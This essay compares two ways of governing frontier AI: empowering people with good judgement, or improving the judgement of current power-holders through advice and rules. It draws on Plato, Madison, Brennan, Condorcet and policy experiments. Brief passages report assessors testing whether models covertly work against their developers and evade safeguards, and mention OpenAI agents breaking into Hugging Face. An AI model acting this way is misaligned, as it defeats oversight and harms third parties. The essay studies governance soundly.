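# Empowering the wise or making the powerful wiser: two strategies for governing transformative technology

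## The question and its terms

The good or harm a powerful technology does depends partly on who decides how people use it and how well they decide. There are two broad ways to get better decisions. One is to move power towards people with good judgement. The other is to leave power where it is and change how its holders decide, either by informing them or by binding them with rules. Philosophers have discussed versions of this choice since Plato. It now arises with artificial intelligence, where a few companies train the most capable general models (frontier models) and decide when to release them.

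A recent case makes the choice concrete. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company found the model too weak at "staying within scope and authorization", meaning that it did not reliably keep to what its user had allowed. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before its rival Anthropic was due to list on the stock market. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from training to internal use and from there to the public. Staff may take their conclusions to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

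Suppose that a legislator, a donor or a board member can make one more change to influence the next decision of this kind. They could get a more careful person onto the committee, or they could influence its current members by giving them better tests or imposing a rule that stops the release when a test fails. The September decision is little help in choosing between these options, because careful managers, good evidence and a binding standard would each have led to the same announcement, and an outsider cannot tell which of them produced it.

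### Older statements of the choice

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks what the cities of his day manage badly and what is the smallest change, ideally a single one, that would put them right. The change he proposes can come about in two ways. Either philosophers become kings, or the men now called kings take up philosophy "seriously and adequately". Why he thinks that knowledge entitles anyone to rule is a separate question. Either way, the same person has both political power and philosophic intelligence, and Socrates wants the city to forcibly exclude those who pursue only one of them.

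Later in the dialogue, in Paul Shorey's translation for *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, Socrates restates the two routes and insists that either or both could happen. He offers little explanation of what would bring them about. Chance might force the few uncorrupted philosophers to take charge, willing or not, or divine inspiration might give a ruler or a ruler's son a passion for philosophy. One such ruler would be enough, he says, given a city that obeys him. That is a large condition, and it leaves nobody who can refuse the wise ruler.

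In *The Federalist 57* (1788), James Madison, one of the framers of the United States Constitution, defended the planned House of Representatives against the charge that its members would sacrifice the many to the few. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written the essay, but scholars generally credit Madison.) Madison argued that a constitution should first find rulers with the "most wisdom to discern, and most virtue to pursue" the common good, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous while they hold office.

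Madison lists five safeguards for the House. Voters will tend to choose people of some merit, who will feel some gratitude for the honour. Their pride and ambition will attach them to the system that raised them. They must face frequent elections, and any law they pass must also bind themselves and their friends. Madison puts most weight on the elections and thinks the other safeguards would be "very insufficient" without them. He also concedes that all five together may fail to control human wickedness.

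Madison relies on elections to choose wise representatives. The precautions he lists are meant to keep them virtuous in office, and none makes them wiser. Plato's two routes concern only who rules and what the ruler knows. Elsewhere in the dialogue he does restrain his rulers, by forbidding the guardians private property so that they do not become masters of their fellow citizens, but this is not part of either route. Neither the two routes nor Madison's essay covers all the options, so it would be a mistake to take the modern choice directly from either.

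More than a century before Madison, Blaise Pascal described a similar choice about justice. To combine justice with power, Pascal wrote in the *Pensées*, we must make what is just powerful or make what is powerful just. He thought the first attempt had failed because people can dispute what is just, whereas anyone can recognise power. They had therefore settled for a debased form of the second, leaving the powerful as they were and calling them just. Both worries also apply to wisdom. People disagree about who is wise, and a ruler who appoints a distinguished advisory board may only look wiser.

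### What the terms mean

Good judgement, or wisdom, here means the ability to choose sound aims and to foresee consequences, including those for other people. It differs from intelligence and technical skill. An engineer may be superb at training models but poor at foreseeing how they will affect strangers. The definition includes aims because foresight alone can make matters worse. For example, better forecasts will help a ruler who wants to plunder do so more efficiently.

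Power is the ability to decide what is done with a technology, even if others object. For example, a safety group that reviews a release has power over it only if the group's objection would stop it. Otherwise the group can only advise, though its advice may still matter a good deal.

Empowering the wise means moving power to people believed to have good judgement. Somebody has to choose these people, and may misjudge them.

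"Making the powerful wiser" covers two activities, advising and constraining. Advising improves the judgement of those who already hold power, through information, training, advisers or tools. Constraining binds whoever holds power, whatever their judgement, through rules, vetoes, audits or removal. Unlike advice, a constraint still works when the holder of power is not persuaded.

OpenAI's outside assessors are mostly an example of advising. On 16 November 2026 the company signed agreements with four research organisations, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not findings merely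 because they are unfavourable. Publication constrains OpenAI slightly, since a damning report would embarrass it, but Apollo only examines and reports, and the decision stays with OpenAI.

The company also decides how much its advisers get to see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in an NPR report that the assessors have very narrow access and that none can read the staff's internal messages (reprinted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

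OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, is an example of constraining. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems with no human involved. At that level, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the rules call for a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A manager might feel sure that such a model is safe and be wrong. If the rule holds, work stops anyway, which improves the decision without improving anyone's judgement.

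Whether the rule holds depends on who can change it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the Critical level. In July, the company's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. A rewrite can tighten rules as well as loosen them, and this one came with new monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs. Still, a company is less tightly bound by a rule it can amend itself than by one that someone else controls.

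Dispersing is a form of constraining that spreads power over many holders so that each checks the others. Like empowering, it moves power, but nobody has to judge whether the recipients are wise. OpenAI appeals to dispersal when it argues that commercial competition limits the concentration of power, a claim reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In the same proposal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, ask for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, but leave open who would enforce them. The philosopher Will MacAskill favours dispersal among states. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argues that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor.

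### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to compare the strategies. Score each holder's judgement by the average quality of the decisions they would make unaided, from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best. An incumbent holds 80% of the power over a technology and scores 0.5. A wiser group holds 20% and scores 0.8. Multiply each score by the holder's share of power and add the results:

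0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56

The table gives this average after three possible changes.

| Change | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Ten points of power go to the wiser group | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.59 |
| The incumbent's judgement rises by 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.60 |
| Ten points of power go to people who score 0.2 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.53 |

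A small improvement in the incumbent beats a sizeable transfer because the improvement applies to 80% of the power and the transfer to only 10%. Raising the incumbent's score by more than 0.0375 would do better than the transfer. Most of the real disagreement is about which of the two is easier to bring about, which the arithmetic does not measure.

The transfer also carries a risk of its own. Suppose that whoever chooses the recipients is right two times in three, and that the wrong recipients score 0.2. A right choice gains 0.03 and a wrong one loses 0.03, so the expected gain is

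2/3 × 0.03 − 1/3 × 0.03 = 0.01

With these scores, someone who picks no better than a coin toss gains nothing on average. Advising is uncertain too, since the incumbent may not listen. If the incumbent takes the advice one time in four, the expected gain is a quarter of 0.04, again 0.01. The difference is that ignored advice leaves things as they were, whereas misplaced power makes them worse. (Bad advice that the incumbent does follow would also make them worse, and the example leaves that out.)

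An incumbent's average decision quality is a poor guide to the value of constraints, because constraints help mainly by preventing the worst outcomes. For example, two incumbents who each make ten decisions could both average 0.5, the first by scoring 0.5 every time and the second by scoring 0.55 nine times and 0.05 once. If a veto blocked each incumbent's worst decision and kept the status quo, also scored at 0.5, the first average would not change but the second would rise to 0.545. Even if the veto also blocked three of the second incumbent's nine good decisions, that average would rise to 0.53.

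Those figures probably understate the benefit, because the 0.05 counts as only one low mark among ten. If that decision causes an irreversible disaster, the later decisions may never be made, and good ones could not make up for it. But a veto can only stop bad decisions, so it cannot produce good ones or protect against the dangers of doing nothing.

### Why transformative technology raises the stakes

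A transformative technology is one that changes how whole societies live and who holds power in them. Two of its features make the choice between the strategies more pressing. The first is that errors may be irreversible. Madison's favourite safeguard is that voters can remove bad representatives at the next election, which helps most when their successors can repair the damage. MacAskill warns in the Wiblin interview that trying to lock in today's best guesses for ever could make errors permanent before anyone can see them. Wise rulers run this risk as much as foolish ones.

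The second is speed. *Emerging technology governance* (2023), from the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, makes the official case for acting early, and its subtitle calls for an "anticipatory framework". Informing people does not always give society more time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* points out that popular science helps outsiders see what is coming, but may also draw more people into research and bring discoveries faster than society can handle.

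AI has recently advanced faster than most institutions can follow. OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical-level model in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026. By 27 October, as Help Net Security reported, a cheap model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had met the same threshold, and OpenAI was selling developers access at $1 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks later. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that it is the first model OpenAI has released to the public at its "High" level for AI self-improvement, a model's ability to help build better models. By comparison, voters elect the House of Representatives every two years, and Apollo's assessors have four months, about twice as long as OpenAI took between shelving one Astra model and releasing the next.

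## The case for giving power to people with good judgement

When a company replaces one model with another within weeks, outsiders cannot examine every decision in time, and no set of rules covers every case. Much then depends on whether the people inside the company would decide well without supervision. Some people will therefore have discretion, and the case for empowering the wise starts from the idea that they should be people who will use it well.

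### The pilot and the voter

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Socrates compares a democratic city to a ship. The owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much good at navigation. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has learned to navigate, and they insist that navigation can't be taught. They crowd round the owner begging for control, drug him or get him drunk, and kill rivals who persuade him first. They praise anyone who helps them win him over as a master navigator, and dismiss the man who studies the seasons, stars and winds as a useless stargazer.

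In Plato's analogy of the ship, the owner stands for the people and the sailors for the politicians. The owner has power but cannot tell who is able to navigate. Sailors win the helm by flattering him rather than by knowing how to steer, so the contest for his favour tends to put the wrong man in charge. Socrates adds that a real pilot will not beg sailors to let him command, just as a doctor waits for the sick to come to him. The person best able to steer may therefore be the least likely to campaign for the job.

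The American philosopher Jason Brennan makes a modern version of the argument in *Against Democracy* (2016). One vote almost never changes the result of a national election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, yet the result binds everybody. Brennan compares voters to jurors. If a jury convicts out of spite or without looking at the evidence, it wrongs the defendant, and nobody should enforce its verdict. He concludes that people have a right to competent, good-faith decisions from anyone who holds power over them, and that electorates often violate this right.

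His remedy is epistocracy, a system in which the law gives more political power to people who know more. A state could limit the vote to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge, or give the educated extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed in 1861. It could let a council of knowledgeable citizens veto laws but not make them. Or it could let everyone vote, test their knowledge at the same time, and estimate statistically what the public would have chosen if well informed.

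Brennan judges political systems by their results. He concedes that people would abuse an epistocracy, as they abuse democracy, and asks for a comparison of the two with all their real flaws. But whoever writes and marks a test for political power holds much of that power themselves. In the most obvious precedent, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, until Congress suspended the tests there in 1965.

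### The careful developer

With AI, no one has to persuade a state to reweight its votes. A group that believes it would handle the technology well can found a company. Its argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this group builds it.
2. The companies at the frontier will have more influence than anyone else over safety research, industry norms and laws.
3. Some of the people who could run such a company would be more careful than others.
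4. So careful people should run one, even though they will be building the thing they fear.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 (Business Today, 2026), sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave and briefly makes this argument. Anthropic admits that its position looks peculiar and calls it a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety". It says it needs customers because commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more say over policy and industry norms.

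Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the scientific reasons for being at the frontier. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how these methods change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models. A company that stayed well behind out of caution could do little of this work.

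Anthropic also acknowledges that research done for safety's sake may bring dangerous technology into use sooner. As an example of restraint, it says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only once its gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

How much a careful developer can achieve depends on how hard safety is. Anthropic thinks that if safety is easy, little depends on what any one company does. If it is difficult but possible, a careful developer can find safe training methods and spread them. If it is impossible, the company's job is to collect the proof and warn others. The argument is strongest in the middle case. In the last case, the company would have to persuade the world to stop building the product it earns its money from.

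Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, has written about considerations for and against this strategy. In *Making the Best of the Most Important Century* (2021), he contrasted a "competition" frame, in which it matters most who develops the technology first, with a "caution" frame, in which it matters most that nobody rushes. He worried that people would overrate the competition frame. In *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022), he described the dilemma of a careful project. If it moves too slowly, less cautious projects deploy dangerous systems before it is ready, and if it moves too fast, it may deploy one itself. He thought such a project could do useful things besides racing, such as testing for danger, sharing safety methods selectively and using its own systems for defence.

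In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Karnofsky discussed the value of a successful, careful AI lab, along with standards, monitoring and information security. By the time of a later interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he thought safety work had changed from frustrating theory to a long list of concrete projects. If he is right, careful people who join AI companies will have concrete safety work to do there. He has a personal interest in the matter because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

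The four steps leave out a premise. A new frontier company must not speed up the race by more than its care is worth. Invented figures show how this could go wrong. Say that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does, and that founding a careful company gives it a 30% chance of leading. The risk falls to

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

If the extra competitor also makes everyone hurry, and this adds three percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the risk returns to 20% and the company has not reduced it. The company could still reduce the risk by making its rivals more careful, but this needs a separate argument. In *Anthropic*, a note on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak complains that the company does not explain why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. He says it also does not discuss the enormous incentives to accelerate that its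 founders, funders and staff would face.

Anyone who thinks they are careful can also make this argument. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) quotes a 2017 email in which Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told Elon Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, who leads the rival lab DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship. They also warned Musk against a company structure that would let him become a dictator himself. A few years later, former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic as a safer alternative. Each group could give roughly the same reason for starting another frontier AI company, so an outsider cannot use that reason alone to decide which group to trust.

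### Would tools for wisdom favour the wise?

In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong proposes a technology that would itself shift the advantage towards careful people. He thinks leading AI companies are aiming for an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself faster and faster. Leong would rather they aimed for a "wisdom explosion", in which people and AI systems, ideally in several cooperating organisations, would use each gain in wisdom to make the next one. He thinks this could work because wiser people are better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question.

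Leong expects ordinary advances in AI to favour the reckless, who gain resources by racing ahead while responsible people are still working out how to act wisely. Tools for wisdom should favour the responsible. Reckless people are less likely to want such tools, especially if they could have more capable AI instead. They would also find the tools harder to build, because the human operators are part of the system and need some wisdom to begin with. If they obtained the tools anyway, they might not know what to ask. If they did use them properly, they might recognise their own foolishness and hand the project to someone more responsible.

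Whether reckless people would want the tools depends on what the tools do. Someone with bad aims may not want help improving them, but foresight is useful to everybody, including a company that wants to know which of its rivals will soon be in trouble. Companies are already trying to build judgement into their products. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" and calls Claude central to its commercial success. If customers will pay for judgement, Anthropic's competitors have a reason to offer it too, and reckless customers can buy it.

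Leong also suggests that fairly weak models might be enough, since the wisest people we know are not all brilliant. He concedes in a note that OpenAI's o1, a model that does better when it spends more computation on an answer, makes this less likely. A bigger problem is that reckless people may ignore the tools and keep building dangerous systems, so the wise would need to either gain enough power to stop them or change their minds. Leong hopes for honest persuasion, but he supports this only with an intuition. He acknowledges that the work is at an early stage and that the idea of a wisdom explosion may turn out to be incoherent. His argument works best for tools that show users their own mistakes, because only people willing to look at their mistakes benefit from such tools.

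### Does being right entitle anyone to rule?

Even if the wise could be sure of gaining power, they might not be entitled to it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepts epistocracy's premises that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better. But he denies that this knowledge gives them authority over everyone else, an inference he calls the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking without having any right to confiscate the cigarettes. Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. He also worries that an educated elite might share biases that nobody has identified, which could cancel out the benefit of its knowledge.

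Brennan replies that his argument does not depend on anyone having a right to rule. He claims only that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others, just as a defendant can reject a drunken jury without saying who should replace it. The reply is good but incomplete, because somebody has to replace the jury. An epistocracy gives that role to some citizens over the objections of others, who can then ask Estlund's question again.

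A company that releases a dangerous model puts people at risk who never bought anything from it, so a careful developer can't answer this objection just by saying that it gives no orders and only sells a product. A better answer is that AI may be an emergency. Estlund himself discusses a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and tells passengers to help the injured. He thinks that a passenger who refuses must still obey, because it would be wrong to refuse. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether its institutions are mature enough to wield it. If they are not, waiting for them to authorise someone could be dangerous.

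The comparison is flawed because the flight attendant did not crash the plane. By contrast, James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025) that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are also building it. In his view, they have cast themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and concentrated control. Each company justifies its speed by pointing to someone less careful, whether a Chinese lab or an American rival, which leaves no room for a pause or for democratic debate.

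O'Sullivan's weakest argument is that developers are motivated only by profit, because a person can profit from a belief and still be right. His argument about inevitability is much harder to answer. He says that powerful AI looks unstoppable because of particular choices about funding, attention and legitimacy. The careful developer's argument starts from the claim that others will build powerful AI anyway. A single company can truthfully say this, but the companies as a group cannot, and neither can the governments that could restrain them. O'Sullivan would rather give citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI and require developers to demonstrate safety before deployment.

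### Who chooses the destination?

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had in effect already handed decisions about nuclear weapons to a small group of guardians, people supposed to rule because of their superior knowledge and virtue. Rule by experts seems most natural in this case because the decisions are technical and secret, and a president may have to make some of them in minutes. But a true guardian must understand which ends are right, want to pursue them, and know the technical means. Specialists usually have only the technical knowledge, and only in a narrow field. Physics cannot settle whether to threaten millions of civilians to deter an attack, or how much risk of war a country should accept to preserve its independence.

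The same gap appears in Plato's ship analogy, since a pilot can know how to reach a port without knowing which port the passengers should want. An AI company's staff may be the best people to estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon. But their skill at training models gives them no special insight into how much of that risk strangers should bear in return for faster medical research.

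Defenders of empowering the wise can answer that they never meant technicians, but people with sound aims as well as foresight. Dahl would then ask how anyone is to identify moral wisdom, for which no examination exists. Defenders can also point out that voters have no special moral insight either. Debating the pseudonymous freedomandutility in *Technocracy vs populism* (2021), a commenter called Taymon cited a Reuters poll in which nearly 70% of Americans wanted "aggressive" action on climate change but only a third would pay an extra $100 a year in tax for it. Taymon also thought that, on moral questions that history has settled, we would usually have done better to side with the experts of the day, and gave William Wilberforce's campaign against slavery as an example. The example is imperfect because British abolitionists also relied on mass petitions, and hindsight makes it easy to pick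 the expert who turned out to be right.

freedomandutility defends public opinion partly as insurance. It brings more moral views into a decision, which helps when nobody is sure which view is correct. A selfish majority also benefits more people than a selfish group of experts would. The author therefore leans towards experts when the options differ greatly in value, and towards the public when uncertainty is high. For threats to humanity's survival both conditions hold, and the rule gives no answer. The author's tentative suggestion is that experts should then try to persuade the public directly, so that the two sides have less to disagree about.

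### Many voters or one expert?

Another objection is that the wise few may not even be more accurate than the many. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. If each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. For 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the chance that at least 51 are right is

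P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101, which is about 0.84

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. So a crowd of people who are each barely better than a coin toss would beat an expert who is right 80% of the time. The result depends heavily on the voters judging independently, as the table shows.

| Who decides | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
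| One expert, right 80% of the time | 80% |
| 101 independent voters, each right 55% of the time | 84% |
| The same voters, all following one source on a quarter of questions | 77% |
| The same voters in five equal-sized blocs, each voting as one | 59% |
| 101 independent voters, each right 45% of the time | 16% |
| Three independent experts, each right 80% of the time, by majority | 90% |

In the third row, the shared source is right 55% of the time, so no individual voter is worse than before. The group is still less accurate than the expert, because on a quarter of questions it has in effect one opinion instead of 101. The expert does better once the voters share a source on more than about 15% of questions. With five blocs, the group is hardly better than one of its members. It does even worse in the 45% row, because when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters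 makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Critics of democracy such as Brennan think this happens on subjects like foreign trade, where many voters share a bias.

None of this supports rule by one wise person, since the best result in the table comes from three experts who check each other. Matching them would take more than 150 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time. But experts can share errors too. Three people who trained together, work for the same company and own its shares may be little more accurate than one of them alone. Condorcet also assumed that the question has a right answer, but Dahl's moral trade-offs may not have one that a vote could discover.

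### Why seeking power provokes resistance

People who seek power for good ends also have to deal with those who don't want them to have it. Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) describes the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and advocates who worry about disasters from advanced AI, as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that they tend to act in ways that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and prefer to hire and fund people who share their concerns. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) announces a typical career move, from a major funder of AI safety work to Anthropic, to help shape Claude's character.

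Ngo points out that selfish people would do many of the same things, so outsiders cannot infer good motives from these actions. Outsiders instead look at who gains power, and push back. His examples include attacks on companies that keep their models closed, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, disputes about whose values AI will follow, and a movement to accelerate open-source AI. He does not show that the community's tactics caused all of this. People who want faster AI would probably have opposed people who want slower AI anyway. Ngo also expects the struggle to get harder, because people who are extremely good at winning power will join in once everyone sees that control over AI matters.

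Ngo suggests two remedies, legitimacy and competence. Pursuing legitimacy means putting more effort into informing the public and preventing any group from gaining too much power. Competence matters because, as the risks become obvious, it will be less important whether decision-makers worry about AI today and more important whether they can respond sensibly to confusing and stressful events. This concedes much to the strategy of making the powerful wiser, since many people already in office may be competent enough once they pay attention. Ngo later added that nobody should see it as their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because people with that mindset come to see every unreasonable person as an obstacle to be controlled.

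Ngo disclosed that he worked at OpenAI at the time, and he granted that AI companies seek power too. Will Aldred replied that safety advocates could also get better at winning power struggles, and that this seemed worth pursuing to some degree even though it would be uncooperative. Lukas Gloor thought that people who still dismissed the risks from AI probably lacked an important kind of competence, particularly if they worked with the technology. Ngo agreed, but said that people who take the risks seriously usually lack a different kind, because people who are good at taking very abstract ideas seriously tend to be worse at acting in complex, fast-moving situations. If so, picking people for their early concern about AI could fill the top jobs with people who foresaw the crisis but handle it badly. He also described the community as unusually focused on elites with similar motivations, which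 makes shared errors more likely.

A later reviewer of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* gave it a score of zero but accepted its factual claims. The reviewer thinks Ngo underestimated how hard it is to keep any prominent issue out of party politics in the United States. In the reviewer's view, more public attention to AI safety will make it more partisan unless there is electoral reform, yet laws are hard to pass without public attention. This counts against the part of Ngo's first remedy that involves informing the public, because doing so would make AI safety more prominent.

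## The case for improving the judgement of those in power

Giving a minister a better briefing doesn't require winning a power struggle. Shifting power to wiser people usually takes an election, a round of promotions or years spent building a company, and other people resist it. Until power shifts, those who already hold it will make the decisions. If a government must decide this month whether to allow the release of a dangerous model, there is no time to elect wiser ministers, but better evidence might reach the current ones before they decide.

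Advising incumbents should also meet less opposition than a bid for control, because better information seems to threaten no one. An incumbent who learns that a policy works can adopt it and take the credit, whereas one who hands over power loses something. As the worked example showed, a small improvement in an incumbent's judgement can do more good than a sizeable transfer of power. However, incumbents may not use what they learn.

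### Plato in Syracuse

Plato himself tried to educate a ruler. The main source is the *Seventh Letter*, which is attributed to him, though scholars disagree about whether he wrote it. In 367 BC the young Dionysius II inherited control of Syracuse, the most powerful Greek city in Sicily. His relative Dion, who admired Plato, persuaded Plato to come and teach the new ruler. Within about four months Dionysius had accused Dion of plotting against him and sent him into exile. He kept Plato in the citadel for a while and, according to the letter, wanted Plato's praise more than his teaching.

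Plato went home, but returned in 361 after Dionysius promised to settle matters with Dion. This time he began by describing how much work philosophy takes, to test whether Dionysius was serious. Dionysius listened to him once and later wrote a book that presented the ideas as his own. Plato could leave only when friends in Tarentum, another Greek city, sent a ship for him. Dion took Syracuse by force in 357, and three years later one of his associates had him murdered. By then Syracuse had tried both routes in the *Republic*, a king who studies philosophy and a student of philosophy who takes power, and both had failed.

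The letter compares an adviser to a doctor whose patient lives unhealthily. The doctor should first tell the patient to change his way of life, and should leave if he refuses. On this view, advice is useful only to people who are already willing to change.

Niccolò Machiavelli, who had served the Florentine republic as an official and diplomat, draws a harsher conclusion in chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written around 1513. He recommends that a prince choose a few wise people, allow only them to tell him the truth, question them about everything and then decide for himself. But he thinks a prince who is not wise cannot be well advised. Such a prince will hear conflicting opinions without knowing how to reconcile them, and won't notice that each adviser is thinking of his own interests. The one exception Machiavelli allows is an unwise prince who hands all his affairs to one very able adviser.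 That prince might be well governed for a time, but the adviser would soon take the state from him.

If Machiavelli is right, people who decide badly will gain less from advice than people who decide well, even though they need it more.

### Mayors who heard about the research

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments. Mayors there are good test subjects because they are directly elected and have wide personal control over local policy.

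In one experiment, researchers asked 764 officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They then offered to sell each official the result of a real study in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further when the study was large. On average they showed no sign of accepting only the findings that suited them, but about a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

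The other experiment measured whether towns adopted a policy. At a convention in 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained trials in which such letters had worked, and the mayors took home a short written summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their town was sending reminders. In the control group 32% of towns were, and attending the session raised the chance that a town was sending them by 10 percentage points.

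That is a large return on 45 minutes. But only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by about

0.379 × 10 ≈ 4 percentage points

The policy was also easy to accept, since reminder letters are cheap and bring in money. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. If so, the mayors were following advice, and their judgement had not necessarily improved.

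### Officials who learned to weigh evidence

In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (2021), Sultan Mehmood, Shaheen Naseer and Daniel Chen describe a trial aimed at improving the judgement of about 200 new officials at an elite academy in Pakistan. The researchers call them deputy ministers, but they were career officials chosen by an examination that some 15,000 people take each year. Each official received one of two books by lottery. *Mastering 'Metrics* explains how to tell whether one thing causes another, for example by running a randomised trial. *Mindsight*, a self-help book, was the placebo. Both groups wrote two essays of 1,500 words on their book, watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed how to apply it at work. The essays counted towards their grades.

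About six months after receiving the books, the officials chose whether a small town's schools should treat children for parasitic worms or install computer labs. The researchers recommended the labs, so that nobody would choose deworming just to please them. They then showed everyone a long-running trial's finding that deworming raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. Among officials trained in econometrics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. The placebo group did not respond to the trial, and some of its members moved their beliefs in the opposite direction.

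The trained officials also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the academy's regular assessments of research methods and public policy. Compared with the placebo group, they were willing to spend about four times as much public money on a randomised trial and half as much on a study that only showed a correlation. In slides from January 2023, Mehmood and colleagues report that a year after the training, the officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by trial evidence, and recommended three times as much money. These recommendations are better evidence than the school exercise because the officials made them as part of their official duties.

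There are two reasons for caution. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) publicly registered the trial in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* only in December 2022, more than a year after the training had ended. Researchers register hypotheses in advance so that they cannot pick the most flattering results afterwards, and registering late gives little protection against this. The team also planned a second trial with tax officers, to test whether the training raises tax collection, but had not analysed it when they gave the January 2023 talk.

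The other reason is that the exercise rewarded officials for trusting one kind of evidence. They saw a strong trial in favour of deworming and nothing comparable about computer labs. Moving towards deworming was reasonable, but an official who always prefers the option with a trial behind it will neglect problems that nobody can run trials on, such as war between nuclear powers and most of the worst risks from AI.

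### Cities that ignored their own results

The Brazilian and Pakistani officials were judging other people's research. Governments might be expected to make better use of trials they had run themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments apply psychology. Most tested a letter or email meant to get people to do something, such as pay an overdue traffic fine. In 21 trials the city reworded a message it already sent, and in the other 52 it sent a new kind of message. The messages were cheap, city staff had helped write them, and lawyers and managers had already approved them.

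The cities kept using the tested message in only 27% of cases. The table shows how the rate varied.

| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| All 73 | 27% |
| Results were worse with the tested message | 25% |
| Results were better, but the difference could be chance | 25% |
| Results were clearly better | 30% |
| City's contact for the trial had since left | 17% |
| City's contact still worked there | 33% |
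| Trial created a new letter or email | 12% |
| Trial changed one that the city already sent | 67% |

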